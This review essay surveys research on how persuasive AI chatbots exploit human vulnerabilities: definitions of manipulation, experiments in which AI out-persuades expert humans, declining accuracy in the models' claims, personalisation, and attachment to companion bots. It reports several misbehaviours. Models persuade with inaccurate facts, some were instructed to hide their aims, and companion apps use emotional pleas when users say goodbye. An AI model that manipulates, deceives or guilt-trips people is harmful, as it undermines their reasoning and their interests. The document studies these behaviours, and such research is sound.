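# Human Cognitive Vulnerabilities to Persuasive AI and Which Most Need Protection

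## What manipulation is and how susceptibility is measured

Persuasion is any communication meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, whether its methods are fair or unfair. Chatbots, which are AI programs that converse in ordinary language, have become a common source of it. Some companies sell chatbots designed to persuade, such as a coach that urges its users to exercise. General-purpose chatbots also influence people incidentally, while helping with a tax form or a quarrel with a sister. Much of this influence is welcome, as when people pay for coaching because they want encouragement.

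*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) describes three ways a chatbot differs from an advertisement. It can adjust to each answer the user gives, it can influence the user over a long conversation in steps too small to notice, and nobody could review more than a small fraction of the conversations.

Researchers disagree about what makes people most vulnerable to persuasive AI. Some point to people's readiness to accept claims they cannot check, and others to emotional bonds with a chatbot, the wish to hear agreement, or the habit of adopting a machine's judgement without noticing. Still others focus on particular groups, such as children or the bereaved, and a few think the alarm is excessive. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as manipulation and what the experiments measure.

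### Five kinds of influence

Suppose Dana opens her phone company's chat assistant to cancel her $9-a-month phone insurance. The company would rather she kept it.

Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject, and its aims are open. The assistant tells Dana that a new screen costs $240 and that she has broken two in three years, which comes to $480 in repairs, compared with $324 in premiums. It also tells her that the company hopes to keep her as a customer. Dana can check the sums and still cancel.

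Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. For example, Dana tells a chatbot that she is waiting to hear about a job. Later, when she is deciding whether to buy phone insurance, the chatbot dwells on how awful it would be to miss the employer's call because of a broken phone. It says nothing false, but insurance would pay for a repair, not help her receive the call. The chatbot is swaying her with a fear that has no bearing on the decision.

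Deception means causing a false belief on purpose. For example, the reply states that half of all phones like Dana's break within a year, when the company's own figure is one in twelve. Deception can also occur without a false statement. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of an airline ticket at "just $199" when unmentioned fees bring the price to $299. El-Sayed and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, but usage varies. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) warns that people who mean different things by the two words risk arguing past each other.

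Coercion leaves the person no acceptable alternative. The company will cut off Dana's line unless she keeps the insurance, and it has the power to do so. Her reasoning is intact, and she understands her position. If the threat were a bluff, this would count as deception instead.

Nudging changes how a choice is laid out without removing options or changing their price by much. For example, the cancellation screen opens with "keep my cover" already ticked, but one tap unticks it. Whether a nudge is also manipulation depends on the details. A ticked box in plain view is mild, but if the company's software delayed the screen until late evening because Dana's records showed that she gives in when tired, most people would call that manipulation.

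### Hidden influence and misplaced levers

Philosophers have tried to say what the manipulative cases have in common. In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator can move, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and make the important things stand out. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of these away from its ideal. In one of Noggle's examples, which is close to Dana's case, Jack reminds his partner Jill of possible lay-offs at her work to make her anxious enough to give in about whose family to visit over the holidays.

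In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) characterize manipulation as hidden influence. The target is unaware of the influence or misunderstands how it works, and could not easily find out. Once people see that someone is steering them, they can take that into account and regain control of the decision.

The two accounts disagree about open pressure. Suppose the assistant replies by sulking about how sad it is to lose Dana after four years, and she knows exactly what the message is for. Noggle counts sulking as manipulation because it gives one side's wishes more weight than they deserve. Susser and colleagues do not, because they think an open guilt trip coerces Dana if she cannot resist it, and if she can resist but gives in, she has merely acted on a bad reason.

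Susser and colleagues also count as manipulation some cases that Noggle's test would probably exclude. In their example, someone plans an evening of martinis against her own better judgement. Her friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though she made a better decision than she otherwise would have. It is hard to see why it would be manipulation by Noggle's test, since the articles drew her attention to something true and relevant.

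The hidden-influence test looks too narrow for chatbots. A program that answers every goodbye with a plea to stay influences people openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are also hard to miss, yet people ordinarily call them manipulation. Noggle admits that his test has a different weakness, because nobody has a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant or which emotion fits.

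This is why the wording is "bypassing or impairing". Taken literally, bypassing reason would cover little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages, but if it meant every influence that isn't an argument, it would include frightening pictures on cigarette packets and a clean shirt at a job interview. Impairing reason is broader than the first reading and narrower than the second, though some borderline cases are disputed. AI researchers have settled on something similar. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often, but not always, covert.

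Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intent, but a chatbot may have none. An algorithm that tests many messages and keeps whichever holds users longest could end up using guilt trips that no person chose. El-Sayed and colleagues instead define manipulative output as output that exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making, so no one has to establish what the machine or its maker intended.

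### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two ways persuasion can harm people. Process harm lies in the influence itself, when it bypasses or overrides a person's reasoning. Outcome harm means the person ends up worse off.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur alone. Dana might keep her insurance for the sound reasons above and then move abroad, where the policy is void. That is outcome harm without process harm, because her reasons were good and she was only missing one fact. Or the talk of the employer's call might frighten her into keeping the insurance, and a week later she drops the phone and saves $231. That is process harm without outcome harm, because the talk interfered with her reasoning but she ended up with more money.

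Susser and colleagues argue that process harm is a real harm because people want their choices to be their own. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to pick the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. The philosopher Sarah Buss is less convinced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulation doesn't take away the victim's power to choose and that much of it is benign, with courtship as her main example. On a common middle view, manipulation always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it.

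The process of manipulation, meaning how a message persuades, is easier to inspect than its outcome, and people agree more readily that a manipulative process is wrong. Outcomes depend on the listener. For example, advice to count calories helps one person and endangers another who is already underweight. However, the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Deciding whom to protect also requires looking at outcomes, because process alone would treat a sales trick and lethal advice as equally serious.

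### Tendencies and circumstances

A vulnerability is anything that makes a person easier to influence against their own interests or judgement. Some vulnerabilities are general human tendencies, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to memory, or judging the same facts differently when the wording changes. Others are circumstances, such as grief, debt or adolescence.

Susser and colleagues, following the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, draw a similar distinction between vulnerabilities that all people share and contingent ones. (*Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) had argued that bioethics relied on the concept without enough theory.) Susser and colleagues divide contingent vulnerabilities into those that come from a group's position in society, such as poverty, and those that come from one person's history or habits. Their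 clearest example of a vulnerability arising from circumstances is from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document. By the newspaper's account, the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt stressed or useless. Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering such targeting.

The distinction between shared tendencies and personal circumstances matters because they call for different remedies. Addressing a tendency everyone shares means changing the chatbot or everyone's habits, but when the vulnerability comes from circumstances, which may be temporary, protection can be aimed at fewer people, provided someone can identify them. In practice the two combine, as when a widower in his first month alone needs company, which most people like, badly enough to take advice from whatever provides it.

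### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers measure how much a chatbot persuades people by comparing those who talked to it with similar people who did not. In a hypothetical study, 1,000 adults rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that their city should charge cars to enter the centre. Half are randomly assigned to a chatbot that argues for the charge, and the other half, the control group, to one that chats about films. Everyone then rates the statement again. The first group's average rises from 48 to 57, and the control group's from 48 to 50. The effect is the difference between the two changes, 9 minus 2, or 7 points.

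The control group is needed because people's opinions change anyway, as they see the news or think harder when asked a second time. Random assignment keeps the groups alike at the start, apart from chance. If people had chosen their own chatbot, those curious about road charges would have picked the first. The initial rating mainly adds precision. If the final ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points, a study this size would use them to estimate the true effect at between about 3.5 and 10.5 points. If initial ratings closely predict final ones (a correlation of 0.8), accounting for them narrows the range to roughly 5 to 9 points.

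Points on different scales are hard to compare, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. A 7-point effect with an SD of 28 is 0.25 SD. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.6, an effect of 0.25 SD would be a shift of 0.4 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 SD moves an average person from the middle of the control group to above about 60 per cent of it. Dividing by the SD can also mislead, because the same shift looks larger when people already agree closely. If the SD were 14, the 7-point effect would count as 0.5 SD.

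Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a British study in which more than 42,000 people discussed political questions with 19 language models. Attitudes moved an average of about 10 points out of 100 compared with a control group.

An average effect of 7 points could mean that everyone moved by 7 points, or that one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest didn't move. To learn whether grief makes people more susceptible, researchers have to compare the effect among bereaved people with the effect among everyone else. Suppose the effects are 12 points and 7 points. The 5-point difference is weaker evidence that grief increases susceptibility than the 7 points are that the manipulation works, because researchers can't assign grief at random, and bereaved people also tend to be older and to live alone.

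A shift in attitude does not show manipulation, because good arguments also change attitudes. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure efficacy, which is how far a model's conversations change beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group, separately from propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative techniques. The same experimental design can track other results, such as hours of use or how often people copy a wrong answer, which matter more than attitudes for studying attachment or deference.

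### A yardstick for "most needs protection"

How much protection a vulnerability needs depends on how many people are exposed, how often something triggers the tendency, how far their judgement then moves, how severe and how reversible the harm is, and whether people can notice and resist the influence without help. Even if manipulation needn't be hidden, hiding it matters for the last factor, because people have a chance to resist an influence they can see.

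Two invented cases show how the parts combine. In the first, shopping chatbots falsely claim that an offer is about to end. In the second, a companion app (a chatbot designed for friendship, romance or emotional support) encourages grieving users to give up a medical treatment.

| | False urgency in shopping | Bad advice to the grieving |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed in a year | 20,000,000 | 50,000 |
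| Encounters per person | 10 | 1 |
| Encounters that change a decision | 2% | 2% |
| Decisions changed | 4,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Decisions people notice and undo unaided | 50% | 10% |
| Harms that remain | 2,000,000 | 900 |

If each unwanted purchase counts as one unit of harm, the shopping trick causes two million units. If each abandoned treatment counts as 1,000 units, the second case causes 900,000, so the shopping trick is the larger problem. At 5,000 units per abandoned treatment, the second case causes 4.5 million and becomes the larger problem. The two are equal at about 2,200 units per abandoned treatment, and experiments can't determine whether the right weight is above or below that. Some people would reject the comparison altogether because they believe no amount of wasted money is equivalent to a life.

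Counting process harm can reverse the ranking again. If every decision that manipulation changed adds one unit of harm, whatever its outcome, the shopping case gains four million units and the treatment case gains a thousand. Even if an abandoned treatment counts as 5,000 units, the shopping case now totals six million and the treatment case 4.5 million.

Evidence about how well people can protect themselves also shifts the ranking, even if nobody's values change. The first weighting sets treatment at 1,000 units and adds nothing for process. Under that weighting, if shoppers learned to catch nine in ten false deadlines instead of half, the remaining harms would fall from two million to 400,000, and grieving people would rank first.

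The sums treat each harm as separate, but Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that low-level harm to individuals adds up to large-scale harm to a society. A chatbot that moved millions of voters slightly in the same direction might not harm any one voter enough to record, and the voters could not undo the election result.

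## The view that people yield to more claims than they can check

On this view, people are vulnerable mainly because specific, fluent claims change their minds, and a chatbot can supply such claims faster than anyone can verify them. People accept most of what they hear without checking it. This usually serves them well, partly because a human speaker knows a limited number of facts and needs time to state them. A chatbot is far less limited in both respects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports about 37 checkable claims per conversation from AI models, in chats that typically lasted 14 minutes, or about one claim every 23 seconds. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about an hour and a quarter.

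Much of the evidence comes from experiments that Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford ran with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political position before and after discussing it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it. The researchers varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant.

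A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points more than the control group. When the model was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, 27 per cent larger. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the simple instruction to persuade: appealing to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing.

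Post-training, which is training after a model has learned from general text, made an even larger difference. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of a version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive.

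Model size and personal information mattered less. Training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model information about the listener added 0.4 points.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more facts. The researchers used a language model to pick out 466,769 checkable claims, and its counts on a sample closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in effect between experimental conditions. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the added persuasion, because a new instruction or round of training also changes other things about a conversation.

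Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people 15.9 points and made 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one across all conditions.

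The false claims may be a side effect of producing so many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 points. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations provides better evidence. It raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive, so models don't have to be inaccurate to persuade people.

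All these models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably produce more checkable claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.0 checkable claims per message from a more recent model given one of the same persuasion instructions, compared with an average of 0.7 in the 2025 experiments. The comparison is loose because the older average includes small and weak models.

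### The contest with expert humans

Early comparisons found AI and humans about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of those studies used models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families, and few of the human persuaders were experts.

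Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals and then chatted by text with either an AI or a human, without the researchers saying which. Every AI had the instruction to rely on facts and evidence. The human persuaders had increasing amounts of help:

| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
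|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a four-round tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues, eight hours of paid research, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

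The debaters included four world champions. Once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI was on average.

The researchers then tried to teach the debaters to catch up. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about half as many claims again per conversation, going from roughly three to between four and five. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over them was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. (The 6.0 compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, while the table uses the AI's average across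 three experiments.)

### Slowing the AI to human speed

Coaching had changed the debaters, but they still could not write as fast as the AI. In the first experiment, their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether this explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a version of the AI limited to the debaters' pace.

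They controlled the timing by holding back each reply for about 92 seconds. Length was harder, because the models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers set a new target every day:

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here ℓ is the new target, E is the average reply length they wanted by the end (51 words), p is the share of the conversations already collected, and M is the model's average reply length so far. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of its conversations, its new target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The slowed AI ended up averaging 55 words per reply.

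At that pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points. In the same experiment, the AI at full speed beat its slowed version by 4.2 points. The two versions exchanged almost the same number of messages with each participant, so longer exchanges don't explain the full-speed version's advantage.

Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect.

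This is the best evidence for the view, but the researchers changed the length and the delay together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made fewer than five, yet they were equally persuasive. The debaters' claims were evidently more persuasive on average, or the debaters persuaded people in other ways.

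Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim might strengthen the case a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one point a particular listener cares about. Or listeners might treat the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last is clearly a mistake in reasoning, and the data cannot show which of the three apply.

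When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### From opinions to actions

The contest's fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to explain concretely what a donation achieves. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered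 participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

In two experiments with 14,779 people in all, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A conversation of about seven minutes increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

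How much a type of conversation changed attitudes did not reliably predict how many signatures it produced. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight instructions in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, increasing signing by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments increased it by 20.6. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from a model that could mix all the techniques.

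The missing correlation is limited evidence that attitude change and signing are unrelated, because it comes from only eight or 15 conditions. In the second experiment, all the effects on signing also fell within a range of 7.5 percentage points, which left little variation to predict. The analysis compares instructions rather than people, so it doesn't show that someone whose mind has changed is no more likely to sign. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing increased mainly among people who already did. People who already agree may need encouragement to act more than they need further information.

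The view therefore explains changes in belief better than it explains action. Some of the tactics also look less like argument. One instruction told the model to have people imagine how they would feel if they failed to act, which could easily turn into the kind of guilt that Noggle counts as manipulation.

### Does it help to know the listener?

Many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its message to each person's character. If tailoring were the main source of its power, keeping personal data away from chatbots would protect people better than limiting or checking the chatbots' claims. The experiments on tailoring seem to contradict each other because they made different comparisons.

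Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that tailoring works. In one of their studies, an earlier OpenAI model wrote an iPhone advertisement for outgoing people and another for reserved people, along with similar pairs for other traits. Participants said which advertisement in each pair was more effective. For three of the four traits, they tended to choose the one that fitted their own personality. A follow-up found much the same when participants knew that an AI had tailored the advertisements. But a tailored message may be more effective than one written for the opposite type of person and still be no better than a good message written for everybody.

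*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) included that missing comparison. GPT-4 wrote political messages tailored to details such as people's age and party. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points, messages tailored to the wrong details by 3.1, and the best general message by 6.2. The effect of the tailored messages was not reliably different from either of the others. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), part of a later exchange with two of the researchers from the advertising study, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result does not show that AI cannot personalise effectively. They had tested one model, one way of prompting it, and mostly demographic details.

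Conversations have produced mixed results too. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short debates against GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew six facts about its opponent, such as age and education, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. This looks inconsistent with the gain of 0.4 points in the much larger 2025 experiments. One possible reason is that Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left no room for a long list of facts and may have made choosing the right argument more important.

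Tailoring may also matter more when the facts leave a decision open. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising shares, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI recommended a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. For some participants, it framed the same evidence to suit their circumstances and values. This increased the proportion who reconsidered their ranking from 35 to 59 per cent and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's recommendation. Participants noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, but didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or correct. Matching the AI's style of speech to their personality had no reliable effect on their rankings.

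Personal touches can even backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the most persuasive version of the assistant was a neutral one that knew nothing about the user, possibly because tailoring and praise made people suspect that the assistant wanted something from them. Relationships with a chatbot also don't seem to depend heavily on personalization. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days, and found that changes in how close people felt to the model came mostly from repeated use.

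Personalisation, then, adds little to the effect of a general argument on political opinions if the argument already makes many claims. It is a more serious concern in personal decisions such as investments, where a change of emphasis can determine the choice.

### Is this a weakness or good reasoning?

People should change their minds when they learn relevant facts. If AI persuades by supplying evidence, the results above might show that people reason better than their critics suppose.

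*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the best support for this objection. The researchers recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue against it. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by an average of 10.9 points out of 100. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When it had to be brief, it wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer claims, and belief fell by 13.8 points. If people simply yielded to the volume of claims, the brief version should have reduced belief less. The researchers suggest that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than supplying a lot of it.

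That doesn't rule out an effect of volume. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half of the full effect, and even the brief AI made nearly 18 claims per conversation. The facts also supported the AI's position, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to reject them.

The contest with expert humans suggests that people respond to anything that sounds like a fact, not only to facts, as the objection assumes. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely associated with persuasion.

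A defender could reply that nobody can check everything, so it is reasonable to give some credit to a source that is usually right. If four in five of a chatbot's claims are true, a sensible listener might discount each of them a little, but the discount ought to grow as the chatbot becomes less reliable. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, it became more persuasive while the accuracy of its claims dropped from 78 to 62 per cent, and its listeners had no easy way to tell that they should trust it less.

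Making every claim true would not fully solve the problem, because a persuader can choose which truths to mention. Suppose 40 equally important facts bear on whether a city should charge cars to enter the centre, with 20 on each side. A canvasser with time for three favourable facts sways the listener slightly. A chatbot that recites all 20 makes the case look overwhelming, although it could have recited the other 20 if instructed to argue the opposite side. A listener who remembers that the speaker chose the facts can allow for this, but only by guessing how many were left out.

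Something similar happened in the experiment with shares. Rahman and colleagues assigned the AI's ranking before the conversation began, so its recommendation carried no information about which share was best. People still moved towards it, and moved further when the AI stressed the points that suited them.

So being moved by evidence is not a weakness in itself, but it becomes one when the listener can't judge the quality of the evidence or see how someone selected it. Rational persuasion also requires open aims, and in the petition experiments the researchers told the models to hide theirs. But openness would not be enough, because when Costello and colleagues warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, its effect was not detectably smaller.

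This makes the weakness hard for people to guard against alone. Someone can notice a chatbot's pleading or flattery, but a false statistic looks like a true one until somebody checks it. For that reason, Hackenburg and colleagues expect the accuracy of AI persuasion to depend less on its audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models. However, the average effect on opinions shrank to about two points within months, so the most serious cases are likely to be those in which someone votes, invests or gives up a treatment before the effect fades.

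## The view that attachment and loneliness are the main weakness

On this view, the main danger is the bond a person forms with a chatbot. One conversation's effect on opinion mostly fades within months, but people can renew a relationship with a chatbot every day. People respond socially to anything that seems to understand them, and many say please and thank you to software. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, suggest that people may be primed to perceive relationships with AI, especially with systems that adapt to one user and can act on that user's behalf. Once someone is attached, the company running the chatbot has influence over how they spend their time and perhaps over their decisions.

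Loneliness, the gap between the company people have and the company they want, should make them more drawn to chatbots. It might also create a loop in which lonely people turn to a chatbot, see less of other people as a result, and become lonelier. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research that found signs of this loop among users of companion apps.

### Liking and wanting

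Addiction researchers distinguish between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can separate, as when a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes goes out in the rain to buy some. If chatbots can also separate wanting from liking, heavy use is poor evidence that people benefit from them or even enjoy them.

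Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in two trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had already used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. In the smaller trial, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

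The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The versions ranged from relationship-avoiding (cold, formal, tool-like) to relationship-seeking (joking, confiding, and talking as if the model had feelings and a past). A steering vector produced the differences. As a language model processes text, it represents each fragment as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. From these they trained one further list of numbers, the steering vector, to be added at a middle layer:

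new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

Adding the vector makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. The multiplier λ sets the strength. If one of the model's numbers is 1.5 and the matching entry in the vector is 0.2, then λ = 0.5 changes the 1.5 to 1.6, and λ = −1 changes it to 1.3. The five versions used λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

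Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

### A month with five versions of one model

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from people growing to like the cold ones.

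Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had ended, a feeling Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. These ratings rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the warmer ones, and averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Over the same month, people's sense that the AI understood them declined.

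Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People are often sorrier about a final parting than a temporary one, so the rise is weak evidence of a growing craving. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to seek AI companionship in the future are better evidence. After four weeks, people who had talked to a warm version rated themselves 6 points higher than those who had talked to a cold one. In the trial with a single conversation, warmth made no detectable difference to this rating a month later.

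Kirk and colleagues also looked for the smoker's pattern in individuals, and found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure means little alone, because random drift in ratings would produce the same pattern in about a quarter of people. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm version of the AI instead of politics with a cold one.

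Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28, not far below the peak. Companies often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues point out that warmth is most appealing in such conversations.

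None of this measurably improved people's psychosocial health, which the researchers assessed with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health and 0.04 SD for social health, and the margins of error rule out a difference much above 0.1 SD. Warm versions improved people's mood slightly more immediately after a conversation, but that advantage shrank over the month. People who spent the month discussing their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than people who discussed British policy, but were no worse off than those who had talked to the AI only once. The conversations about feelings may therefore have been a missed opportunity rather than harmful.

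At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a farewell conversation. Pay was fixed, so anyone who accepted spent extra time without extra pay. Forty-four per cent accepted, and they reported more separation distress than those who declined (66 points against 36). Good manners may explain some of the farewells, but the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high in the month-long trial as in the single-conversation trial. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is only suggestive. Participants said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions. Many also said goodbye to the coldest version, and 16 per cent of them felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

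### Pleas at the moment of leaving

If attachment gives companies influence over people, an obvious time to use it is when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

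| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

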